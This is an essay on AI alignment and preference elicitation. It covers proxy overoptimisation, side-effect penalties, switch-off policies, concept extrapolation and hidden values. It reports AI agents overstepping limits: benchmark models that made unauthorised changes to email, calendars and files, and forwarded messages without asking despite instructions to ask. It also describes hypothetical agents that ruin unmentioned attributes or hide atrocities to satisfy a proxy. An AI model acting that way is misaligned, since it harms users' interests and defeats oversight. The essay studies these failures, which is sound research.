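So far, Ana's agent has only chosen among existing flats. An agent that can also change a flat can go wrong in more ways. Suppose Ana gives it a fixed budget and asks it to make her flat as quiet as possible. It starts with heavy curtains and better windows. If it keeps going, it bricks up the windows, seals the air vents and spends the money she needed for heating. Every step makes the flat quieter, but when Ana said that quiet was better, she assumed the flat would still have its usual daylight, fresh air and warmth. Her comparison no longer applies once the agent has taken those away.

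Searching through enough options can do the same damage without any building work. The quietest of five flats is probably ordinary in other ways, but the quietest of a million at the same rent may well be a windowless basement. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that a system optimising only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

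### When the loss has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the problem with a human and a robot. The human's true utility rises with each of L attributes of the world. The robot's objective rises with some of these attributes and omits the rest. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so once the resources run out, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

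Suppose a budget of 12 is split among three attributes, and true utility is the sum of their natural logarithms, so each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before. The robot's objective, or stated score, counts only the first two.

| Split | Stated score | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
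| 5.995, 5.995, 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

A robot that starts from a split of 2, 2, 8 raises true utility at first. After 4, 4, 4, every gain in the stated score lowers true utility. As the split approaches 6, 6, 0, the score approaches its limit of 3.584, while true utility falls without bound. True utility is still zero when the score is within 0.005 of that limit, so the robot does unlimited damage to gain the last 0.005 points.

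Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them a little and use the freed resources to raise its score. This need not be disastrous. If the third attribute could not fall below 2, the robot would stop at 5, 5, 2, which is better than 2, 2, 8.

Their main theorem gives the conditions for unbounded loss. Suppose that for every level of true utility u, however low, the affordable states with a true utility of at least u form a compact set when the floors are ignored. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either unaffordable or worse than u. Then, for any u, fully optimising any incomplete objective brings true utility down to u or lower, provided that an unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. If the condition fails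 for some u, the robot can maximise at least one incomplete objective without this guaranteed loss.

In the proof, the states with a true utility of at least u form a compact set, so one of them has the highest stated score. From that state, the robot can lower an unmentioned attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a stated one. The score is now higher than any in the set, so the new state must lie outside it, with a true utility below u. A robot that gets close enough to the maximum score therefore has to push true utility below u.

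The set is usually compact when each attribute adds less utility the more of it there already is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in true utility from each extra unit of resources spent on it. In the last row of the table, the third attribute is about 600 times as sensitive as either of the others, but the robot's objective gives it no reason to move any of the budget back to that attribute.

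The conditions that matter most in practice are shared resources and low floors. If the attributes did not share resources, the robot would have no reason to lower the ones it ignores. Neth points out that the theorem shows only what would happen if the floors were low enough, and that compactness excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. Optimisation can still do harm when the loss is limited. If we replace each logarithm in the example with ln(1 + x), optimisation lowers true utility from 4.83 at 4, 4, 4 to 3.89 at 6, 6, 0, but no further.

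Neth therefore proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some unmentioned attribute is now above its floor, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. Full optimisation then leaves people worse off than when they started. For example, a university department that maximises its number of publications may end up with many trivial papers and less research of any value. This condition is easier to believe than compactness, though it doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

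### Keeping everything else as it is

The most direct remedy is to hold the unmentioned attributes at their present values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the objective scores the stated attributes correctly with the others fixed, every gain in the stated score is an equal gain in true utility. However, this prevents the robot from making useful trades between stated and unstated attributes. Starting from 1, 3, 8, it could reach 2, 2, 8 and raise true utility from 3.18 to 3.47, but it could never reach 4, 4, 4 because the third attribute, which is unmentioned, must stay at 8.

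The robot also needs to know what to hold fixed, and nobody has a full list. Designers can try to do without one by penalising every change, or by penalising worlds unlike the ones people know. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tested a penalty on every change in a small simulated room with a moving toy train. The robot immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in the same place.

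They also tested relative reachability, which penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. This protected the train, since breaking it is irreversible. But it also discouraged irreversible changes that people want, such as using up a battery to keep the train running.

### Inferring preferences from the present

Shah and colleagues propose using the present state of the environment to tell wanted changes from unwanted ones. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so that state is evidence about preferences they forgot to mention. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, the people who live there have probably been walking around it.

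Their robot assumes that a person, Alice, acted in the room for some time before it arrived and usually chose the better action. It then searches for the weights on features, such as broken vases, that make the present state most likely, and adds these inferred preferences to the stated objective. The table compares this method with the two penalties.

| Test | Stated objective only | Penalise any change | Penalise lost options | Infer from present state |
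|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Replace the train's battery, when told to keep it running | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Replace the train's battery, when told only to reach a door | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
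| Avoid a vase that Alice never passed | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the apple test, the robot saw two apples in a basket and inferred that Alice wanted more apples there. In the last test, the vase was far from Alice's route, so its survival gave no evidence that she cared about it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it did avoid this vase, because it considered routes on which she would have had to walk around it.

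The robot had a lot of help in these tests, because it knew exactly how its world worked and the researchers had chosen the features. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced much of this help with learned models. Their program reproduced a skill in a physics simulator after seeing a single state sampled from an expert's behaviour.

People also value things that nobody arranged, and those preferences are harder to infer. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. In Ana's present flat, we can infer from the bookshelves she built that she wants room for books. We can infer very little from the high ceilings, which came with the flat, although she might hate to lose them. Inferred preferences also tend to favour leaving things alone, while a request usually asks for a change, so someone has to decide how much weight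 to give each.

### Staying uncertain and stopping short

An agent can also allow for the possibility that its objective is missing something. Suppose that in the three-attribute example it thinks there is a 1% chance that the third attribute matters as much as the others, and a 99% chance that it doesn't matter. The split with the highest expected utility is then 5.97, 5.97, 0.06, which has a true utility of 0.76. If the agent puts the chance at 50% instead, the best split is 4.8, 4.8, 2.4, with a true utility of 4.01. Assigning a small probability to the third attribute therefore avoids the worst outcome but still allows a large loss. This method doesn't protect attributes that the agent has never considered.

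Uncertainty about a person's utility also gives an agent a reason to consult people, as in the assistance game that Benavoli and colleagues studied. A standard neural network that outputs only a single best estimate of that utility doesn't represent this uncertainty.

Naming every attribute doesn't solve the problem either. An agent certain that the third attribute had a hundredth of the weight of each of the others would also choose 5.97, 5.97, 0.06. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to objectives that include every attribute but misjudge the trade-offs. If there is a very bad state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some objective of this kind leads a strong enough optimiser to an equally bad outcome. In the paper's example, an agent running a restaurant values both the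 number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. They suggest designs that optimise less hard, such as a quantiliser. It picks at random from the best-scoring options, say the top 10%, instead of always taking the best. A quantiliser would be unlikely to choose the windowless basement for Ana, but it still could.

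Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also argue for limits. They study highly capable agents with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Under their conditions, improving the objective enough to avoid catastrophe would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe, because serious harm takes skill. For example, an incompetent coding agent at an electricity company would struggle to get any software change accepted.

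Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount produces good outcomes. In the three-attribute example, a robot that went from 2, 2, 8 to 5, 5, 2 and stopped would have done some good. But choosing the right limit requires some knowledge of true utility, which the stated objective leaves out.

### Stopping to ask

People can supply some of that knowledge while the agent works. In a second version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human checks the state at regular intervals and can change the objective or switch the robot off. If the robot may waste resources, switching it off at once gives the human the best guaranteed outcome, because the robot could ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in its score. The human can do better if the robot lowers unmentioned attributes only as far as raising the stated ones requires. The human can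 then state the attributes with the highest sensitivity, and each step improves the outcome if it is short enough. Starting from 2, 2, 8, the human would state the first two attributes and stop the robot at 4, 4, 4.

Combining these questions with fixed background variables works even better in theory. At each step, the human names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. If the attributes start at 2, 3 and 7, the robot first equalizes the first and third, giving 4.5, 3 and 4.5. It then equalizes the first two, giving 3.75, 3.75 and 4.5. True utility rises from 3.74 to 4.11 and then 4.15, and further steps approach the best possible value of 4.16.

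Neth objects that the human must be able to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and that a human who could do so would have little need for an incomplete objective. A less demanding policy is to stop the agent whenever things seem to be getting worse. People may then stop it too late if the harm takes time to appear, or stop a useful agent because of an unrelated misfortune. The policy also assumes that the agent lets people switch it off.

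Even a willing person may not know what to mention. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for agents that work with users, includes preferences that an agent can't draw out with direct questions and must first show the user relevant facts to uncover. Ana may not think to ask for a lift until she learns that a flat is on the sixth floor.

The early experiments used small simulated rooms, but researchers now test language-model agents on everyday computer tasks. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 tasks with unstated requirements. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space does not cover active projects or files without a backup. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of tasks. That figure is low partly because the test includes only tasks that at least one leading model had failed.

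*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects more directly. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each specifies which changes the user has authorised. Eleven models completed 89.2% of the tasks on average but made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests, although the models were instructed to ask if a request was unclear. For instance, when two emails matched a description, some models forwarded one without asking.

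Agents that completed more tasks did not reliably cause fewer side effects. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both completed about 88% of tasks, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Newer models may do better. These failures also come mostly from guessing or doing too much, so they don't show what happens when a very capable agent pushes one objective to its limit.

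In a smaller experiment with three models and 115 tasks, requiring agents to ask for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but the share of completed tasks fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Training agents to ask may require examples of good questions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares several ways of training models on examples of mistakes, and none of the models learned to ask which contact a user meant. The paper also describes guards outside the model that block actions that are hard to reverse. Such a guard could let Ana's agent shortlist flats freely but stop it from signing a lease she hadn't read.

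## Extending comparisons to distant situations

Suppose Ana says she prefers a short commute to a long one, all else equal. At the time, a flat with a short commute is also near the city centre, close to her friends, and gives her longer evenings. Then her employer closes its office and everyone works from home. The commute is now zero from every flat, but only some flats are near the centre, so her comparison no longer helps anyone choose a flat for her. She never had to say which of the benefits that came with a short commute she cared about.

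Armstrong calls a situation morally distant when this happens to the concepts behind people's strong preferences. He explains in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* that this distance has nothing to do with space or time. Ancient China is more distant than *Star Wars*, even for people who live in China today. A world with spaceships and today's morality isn't distant at all.

His main example is a race of willing slaves, like the house elves in *Harry Potter*. The word "slave" normally brings to mind someone who suffers, works under threat and wants to be free. These associations would not hold for a race created to enjoy serving, and it is unclear how much of our objection to slavery would still apply.

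We would still not want to be slaves ourselves. Some decisions would also stay easy, since there is no point in freeing people who would hate to be free. Armstrong makes the same point with Douglas Adams's animal that wants to be eaten. Eating it is no worse than eating an animal that wants to live. In the longer term, it is harder to decide whether we should change the slaves' desires so that they want freedom. If forcing the change on them would be wrong, would slow manipulation with the same result be any better?

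### Three judgements about being poor

A person can have views about a life they have never lived, and those views may differ from the ones they would have while living it. Armstrong imagines X, who is not poor, and separates three judgements:

- If X were poor, X would put consumption before saving.
- X now believes that, if poor, they would put saving before consumption.
- X now believes that, if poor, they would ask their personal accountant for the best savings plan for poor people.

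Armstrong discards the accountant because poor people don't have one. X's answer may still show that X would want advice, but X has pictured the wrong situation.

X doesn't now have the preferences X would have when poor, and may never have them. This is a reason not to treat them as X's true preferences, even though a poor X would know what poverty is like. They also depend on how X becomes poor, since medical bills, alcoholism and one bad investment could each leave X with different priorities. If an agent acts on whatever X would come to want, and can influence how X gets there, it can choose the preference it will later satisfy.

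X's present belief in saving is at least a preference X actually has, but it would probably change if X became poor. Suppose X arranges for a tenth of any future income to go into an account that nobody can open for twenty years. If X later became too poor to pay for heating, X would resent having made that rule before ever experiencing the cold.

Armstrong leaves open which of the two judgements should get priority. He wants a method of combining preferences that gives an acceptable result either way, but he doesn't show that his own method does so. Until someone does, an elicitor should record each judgement separately, along with the situation in which X made or would make it.

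Recording X's present views doesn't protect X from manipulation either. *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, a 2026 post by Armstrong, points out that people have no settled view of what would count as pressure or trickery in some future situations. An agent loyal only to their present values could push them into such a situation without violating those values. Even familiar cases are hard to judge. "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain" is coercive, but we would want to hear it if it were true, provided the agent hadn't caused the danger or let it develop.

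### How well people imagine other lives

X's present view of poverty is only as reliable as X's idea of what being poor is like. Researchers have tested such ideas most thoroughly for illness and disability, because they can compare the answers of people who imagine a condition with those of people who have it.

In *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public*, Sackett and Torrance (1978) asked people to trade length of life against health. Members of the public valued a year on kidney dialysis at about 0.39 of a year in full health, while dialysis patients valued it at about 0.56. The public may have been too gloomy, or the patients may have lowered their standards.

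Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tried to separate these explanations in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*. For a week, 49 dialysis patients and 49 similar healthy people reported their moods at random moments on handheld computers. The study found no evidence that the patients were less happy, though a sample of this size could miss a small difference. Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected to be much less happy. But they also underestimated their own ordinary mood, so their mistake was partly about moods in general.

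A value of 0.56 implies that the patients would give up 44% of their remaining years to be healthy, even though the moods were similar. An elicitor who looked only at mood would miss this preference.

Studies give mixed evidence about how much disability lowers well-being. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people for *The disability paradox*, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. But Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, followed 679 people in one national survey and 272 in another from before they became disabled to years afterward. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the survey and the severity of the disability, and recovered little. Lucas's evidence about the effect of disability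 is stronger because it compares people with their earlier selves. Outsiders are right that disability often makes life worse, but they can easily exaggerate the effect, as the students did with California's climate.

People can misjudge a situation even after living through it. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) found in *Mispredicting and Misremembering* that kidney patients expected a transplant to improve their lives more than it did. Afterward, they remembered life before the transplant as worse than they had reported at the time. Someone who has been both rich and poor could similarly misjudge poverty.

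Ordinary distance may also change which features people focus on. According to construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, that happen to others, or that are unlikely. In an experiment from *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future decisions* (Liberman and Trope, 1998), students choosing between an easy but dull assignment and a difficult but interesting one leaned more towards the interesting one when the work was weeks away. Ana might likewise think about peace and quiet when she imagines moving next year, but about carrying boxes upstairs when she imagines moving on Saturday.

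The evidence for the theory is weaker than it once appeared. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) combined 267 experiments and found effects of about half a standard deviation. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) then corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and concluded that researchers had substantially overestimated both the evidence and the size of the effects. *Does Temporal Distance Influence Abstraction?* (Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, 2021) reports a large experiment with a plan fixed in advance. People who thought about a day a year away preferred more abstract descriptions of actions than people who thought about tomorrow, by 0.28 standard deviations. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) failed to replicate a similar effect for unlikely events.

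An effect this small and uncertain gives the elicitor a reason to ask about practical details when the subject is remote, but it wouldn't justify adjusting anyone's answers by a fixed amount.

### A penalty for ambiguous situations

If nobody can say how a person's preferences apply to a situation, it may be best not to create that situation. Armstrong proposes an automatic penalty for worlds in which the usual associations of a strong preference no longer hold. Robots without consciousness would then be better than willing slaves, and meat grown in a vat better than animals that want to be eaten. He also considers a world of computer copies of people that resemble the originals but have lost something in the copying. Such a world might contain no human flourishing, so avoiding it would be safer than working out which human preferences still apply there.

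The penalty applies only at first, and only where the person's other preferences don't settle the matter. It is a preference the person may not have, which Armstrong adds as part of the method for combining preferences.

*Toy model piece #3* applies the idea to 202 worlds, each with between 0 and 100 smiling people and either chocolate or art. If the agent does nothing, the world will have art and 45 smiling people. The nearby worlds are the eleven with art and between 40 and 50 smiling people, and the other 191 are distant. The person prefers more smiles among the nearby worlds but has no preference about the distant ones.

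Each nearby world's score is the number of nearby worlds it beats minus the number that beat it. A nearby world with n smiling people scores 2n − 90, and the scores run from −10 to 10. Every distant world gets 0 because nobody has compared it with anything, so the five nearby worlds with fewer than 45 smiling people rank below every distant world, including one with chocolate and nobody smiling.

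Armstrong corrects this with a second preference, for any nearby world over any distant one. He rescales the two preferences to comparable sizes and adds them. The second preference assigns each distant world −11/191, so that its values average zero over all 202 worlds.

| World | Smiles, original score | Smiles, rescaled | Nearby over distant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art, 50 smiling | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
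| Art, 45 smiling | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Art, 40 smiling | −10 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any distant world | 0 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

All the nearby worlds now rank above the distant ones, but only by a small margin. If the person had a second preference that ranked the nearby worlds in the same order and with the same strength, the worlds with 40, 41 and 42 smiling people would fall below the distant ones again. The penalty therefore has to grow with the preferences it is meant to outweigh. Armstrong suggests scaling it differently from the preferences, because it is part of the method and not something the person wants.

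The model also illustrates a drawback of sharp boundaries. A world with art and 51 smiling people counts as distant, so it ranks below one with art and 40, although no concept breaks down between 50 smiles and 51. The number of smiles is only a proxy for moral distance here. A real penalty would have to depend on how far the person's concepts had broken down, and the model includes no way to measure that.

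### Whether the penalty is justified

Armstrong admits that the rule favours the status quo. He defends this by saying that we should be prudent when we define our values, even if we later act on them boldly.

A reader of his post tested this by reversing the question. The reader imagined a world in which everyone is happier than we are because their desires fit together perfectly, but nobody can conceive of liberty. If that world already existed, should we change it into ours? If we wouldn't, it is hard to justify refusing to change ours into it, unless the present state deserves special weight. After several such cases, the reader found the answers unclear and accepted some bias towards the status quo.

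Armstrong replies that we can decline to change a willing slave race and still prefer that it had never existed. His aim is to represent the values of a particular person at a particular time, so their present values do get a special place. The reader worries that this would permit only changes that make nobody worse off. Armstrong answers that this fixes the person's values, not the state of the world. Someone whose values let one group's gain outweigh another's loss can still approve of that trade.

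Another reader asked about a wizard who brainwashes an ordinary person into becoming a willing slave. Most people would want to reverse the spell, so why not also change a race that someone created to be willing slaves? One answer in the discussion is that the brainwashed person used to have preferences about their own future, and reversing the spell partly satisfies them. But people also have preferences about their descendants and about strangers, and anyone who gives this answer has to explain why those should count for less.

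Armstrong concedes that the rule partly overrides what people want, but other preferences can override the rule. He thinks the traditional associations of sexuality have already broken down and those of gender are breaking down. Someone who wants to be guided by their own reflection on these subjects may be happy with the result, and that preference should then override the penalty. This reply works less well for a person who has never thought about the matter. The penalty then determines the outcome for them, and an agent that keeps them away from new situations also prevents them from finding out whether they would have liked those situations.

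Another reader argued that no special rule is necessary, because caution follows from maximising uncertain estimates. In this view, an agent that greatly overrates one of many possible worlds will bring that world about, while underrating one only makes it miss an opportunity.

For example, suppose a familiar world is worth 5, and an agent compares it with 1,000 distant worlds. The true values of the distant worlds have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, but the agent's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be about 33. An agent that takes this estimate at face value will give up the familiar world for one whose true value is probably near 1. An agent that allows for its errors divides every estimate by 26, because real differences between the worlds account for only 4/104 of the variance in the estimates. The highest estimate then falls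 to about 1.3, so the agent keeps the familiar world.

This is a good argument where a situation is hard to judge, but it depends on two conditions. The agent must not expect distant worlds to be excellent on average, because allowing for error moves each estimate towards that average. There must also be a true value to estimate, and Armstrong thinks that people often have no settled preference about distant situations.

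### When a model splinters

An agent can't avoid every new situation, so Armstrong also worked on how to carry preferences into new ones. He calls the problem model splintering, which happens when someone moves to a new model of the world in which the features behind their goals are no longer well defined. Concept extrapolation means extending those features to the new model.

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong gives examples from science and morality. The everyday idea of temperature developed into two concepts, a physical quantity and the feeling of heat or cold, which don't always match. The statement that all men are created equal led fairly directly to votes for women, although its writers didn't intend that. In an easy case, a car is still a car after someone paints it a new colour.

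Armstrong, in *“Generalised” models*, describes a model by three things: a set of features, a set of environments in which they apply, and a probability distribution that connects them. The robot that sorts red cubes (rubes) and blue eggs (bleggs) shows what can go wrong. In training, every rube is red, smooth and dark, and every blegg is blue and furred and glows. Suppose the robot's reward is the number of rubes. It could calculate this as

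α × (red objects) + β × (smooth objects) + γ × (cubes) + δ × (dark objects),

for any weights that add up to 1. All these formulas agree in training, because each rube adds 1 to every count and each blegg adds nothing.

If a red, dark, furred egg now arrives, it scores α + δ, which is 1 if the robot counts red objects, 0 if it counts cubes, and 1/2 if the four weights are equal. The reward has splintered, because several reasonable extensions of it disagree. If the new objects had only been slightly purplish rubes, still smooth, dark and cubic, every version of the reward with positive weights on those three features and none on colour would have agreed, so the change of colour wouldn't have mattered.

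Much here depends on what counts as "reasonable". The robot could also count all red objects except the next one it sees, and that rule fits the training data too. Armstrong excludes such rules because they aren't simple or natural, but he has no exact measure of naturalness. His interviewer raised the same problem with the example of a person who wants a high bank balance but might want a low one as soon as some public record reaches a certain length. Armstrong would ignore that possibility unless the person's words or actions hinted at it. People do the same when they predict the physical world, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn a preference otherwise.

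### Purple cubes and stranger things

*Full toy model for preference learning* follows the robot into less familiar territory. Purple cubes and purple eggs start to arrive, and Armstrong sees three obvious ways to extend the robot's goal:

- Ignore purple objects. The robot then needs a sharp line between a purplish rube and a reddish purple cube.
- Treat a purple cube as partly a rube, and scale down the reward for putting it in the rube bin.
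- Use the two spare bins in the room for the purple cubes and purple eggs, so that the task becomes sorting each object into the bin it fits best.

The robot's earlier preferences fit all three. The choice between them depends on how its learning method extends concepts, on a default its designers pick, or on its meta-preferences.

A purple icosahedron, which has twenty flat faces, is harder. Its colour is halfway between red and blue, and it is roundish like an egg but has edges like a cube. This robot associates rubes most strongly with their colour and next with their sharp edges, so it treats the object as closer to a rube. A robot that gave more weight to roundness could do the opposite, and neither would be mistaken about the object.

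Then the conveyor belt brings objects that look like neither rubes nor bleggs. Some are alive, some change shape, and some float or shine. The robot can press a button that stops them from coming. If it cares only about what goes into the bins, it can leave the strange objects alone without losing anything, so the button has no value to it. If it also dislikes letting rubes and bleggs leave the room on the belt, each strange object is a risk. A rube glued to a blegg might count as either, and the robot could lose value by letting it go or by putting it in the wrong bin. A cautious robot would give up something to press the button, but never more than the largest penalty it could suffer by ignoring the object.

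The value of avoiding ambiguity therefore depends on ordinary preferences. If the robot's meta-preference that only the bins should matter takes effect, the robot no longer has a reason to press the button.

Where an agent can't avoid a situation, it can try to satisfy several extensions at once. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of their values, though he calls this a placeholder for a better method. Suppose the agent has ten units of a resource to divide between two extensions, and each unit adds 1 to the value of the first or 2 to the value of the second. If the agent maximised the sum of the plain values, it would give all ten units to the second. If it maximised the sum of the logarithms, it would give five units to each, because an extension's first unit raises that sum much more than its tenth.

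No method of this kind works when the best outcomes under one extension are exactly the worst under the other. Such methods also require the right extension to be on the list. Armstrong denies that human values have a true essence that would settle which extension is right, so he doesn't think theory can show that extrapolation must succeed or must fail.

### Tests of concept extrapolation

Armstrong co-founded a company, Aligned AI, to test these ideas on real learning systems. Its first test, in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, used photographs of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled examples, smiling faces always had the word "HAPPY" and other faces had "SAD". The labels fit both reading the faces and reading the words, so they can't determine which task someone wants the program to do.

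The program also received unlabelled photographs, some of which paired a smile with "SAD" or the reverse. It had to learn both classifications, and a person could then pick one. When a tenth of the unlabelled photographs were mismatched in this way, the company's method scored 92.5%. A program that behaves mostly at random can score 75%.

The unlabelled photographs of new situations show which features can vary independently, although they don't show which ones matter to anybody. Armstrong explains in the AXRP interview that even an image of a zero above another zero has hundreds of features, such as the upper left curve of each digit. Someone who sees a zero above a one learns that the useful division is between the top digit and the bottom one.

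*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains two or more classifiers together, all of which must fit the labelled data. The method also finds the unlabelled cases where the classifiers already disagree most and trains them to disagree there with more confidence. It doesn't train them on the other unlabelled cases. The user has to assume a minimum rate of disagreement in advance. With 1,000 unlabelled images and a minimum of 10%, for example, the method would train the first classifier to answer yes and the second to answer no on 50 images, and the reverse on another 50.

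The results depend heavily on that assumption. In tests on six sets of images and text, the version with an assumed minimum of 10% did best when the concepts actually disagreed in 10% of cases, and worse as they disagreed more often. The version with a minimum of 50% did best from 50% upward and poorly below that. One rival method worked best at 50% and another at 100%. Daniels and colleagues can estimate the rate from unlabelled data, but in a distant situation there may be little data of any kind.

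*Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* gives more reasons to be cautious about methods that learn several hypotheses and then choose one. Using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and the best algorithm depended on the unlabelled data. Adding more hypotheses didn't solve the problem.

Agents face the same difficulty. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must avoid monsters and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

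In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied concept extrapolation to this game. Their agent looked at 50 new levels without receiving any reward and formed two hypotheses about its goal, which amounted to "get the coin" and "go right". A person saw one picture for each hypothesis and chose one of the hypotheses. The agent then trained on the new levels with that hypothesis as its reward. The table gives results on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

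| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, with or without jumping | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Averages the two hypotheses, with no human choice | 65.42% |
| Follows the hypothesis a person chose | 71.70% |

A single answer from a person improved performance by about six percentage points. The agent also turned back for coins it had passed, which the ordinary agent didn't do, but it still missed the coin in 28% of levels. We can't tell how many of these failures came from a poor grasp of the goal rather than a lack of skill, because we have no results for an agent that received the real reward on these levels.

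An elicitor could ask Ana the same kind of question by having her choose between two flats. One is near the centre but an hour's travel from the places she now visits, and the other is far out but close to them. Her answer would show whether the part of "short commute" she wants to keep is being near the centre or having a short trip to the places she visits.

Language models can also extend a preference from the wrong feature. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed nine models between 5 and 40 choices made by an imaginary user, who always preferred options that paired a particular value with a particular superficial feature. For example, the user might always choose an assistant that avoided harm and wrote formally over one that was fair and wrote informally. The models then had to predict whether the user would choose a formal, fair assistant or an informal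 one that avoided harm. On average, they followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Telling them to follow the value raised the rate, but it stayed below 50%.

The user's choices fitted both explanations equally well, so the models made no logical error in choosing the superficial one. The test relies on the normative assumption that a person's values are the better guide, which most people would probably share. Newer models may do better. The safest answer was to ask the user, but the test didn't allow it.

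An agent can ask only if it notices that something is wrong. In *Value generalisation 2*, Armstrong argues that people notice this largely by instinct and that language models don't do so reliably. His example draws on the story in which Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told a recent model, Claude Fable 5, that Diogenes was gripping a small pale fellow by the neck and arguing that he was too stupid to be human. The model answered that the fellow was clearly human and advised Diogenes to use a chicken instead.

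This is one prompt to one model, and the description would fool many people too. A commenter added that anyone standing in front of Diogenes would see far more than those few words convey. Both points are fair, but an agent that learns a person's preferences from conversation often has only the words. If those words leave out the feature that matters, careful reasoning about the other features won't recover it.

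## Judging whether stated preferences reveal full values

Even a complete record of Ana's answers may not cover everything she cares about. She might move into the flat that best fits her answers and be unhappy there, or be content only because she doesn't know something about it. The record can miss a value for four reasons, and each leaves different signs.

| Why the value is missing | Example | How it shows itself |
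|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked | Whether Ana would mind living above a restaurant | She answers at once, and in the same way whatever the wording |
| She didn't notice a feature | Damp in the corner of a photograph | Her ranking changes when someone points out the damp, and she calls the earlier ranking a mistake |
| She can't observe the thing, or it doesn't exist | Whether the landlord forced out the last tenant | Her rankings follow appearances, but she says she would object to being fooled |
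| She had no preference until someone asked | How much a shared roof garden is worth to her | Her answer moves with the wording or an irrelevant number, and she has no reason to trust one answer over another |

These signs aren't perfectly reliable. People can usually find a reason for whatever they last said, so an invented preference may look like a corrected one. Values about things Ana can't observe are the hardest to find, because she could live in the flat for years without learning anything that would change her answers.

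### Values about things nobody sees

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. The person would much prefer the same world without the genocide, but ranks the two worlds about equally because the pictures don't show it. In a few other worlds, the pictures include a news broadcast about mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low.

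Even with faultless statistics, the AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news. Suppose 100 of the worlds contain a genocide, but the graves appear in the pictures from only 20 of them, and the person ranks only those 20 low. The rule "this person dislikes genocide" predicts a low ranking for all 100 and is wrong about 80, while "this person dislikes seeing mass graves in the news" is right about all 100. An AI that acted on the better-fitting rule would hide atrocities instead of preventing them.

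Wentworth's explanation is that people's values depend on latent variables, which are quantities in someone's model of the world that they infer and never directly observe. For example, we infer another person's happiness from their smile, which may be forced. People care about the actual state of these variables, not their own estimates. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life, but never find out whether this is true.

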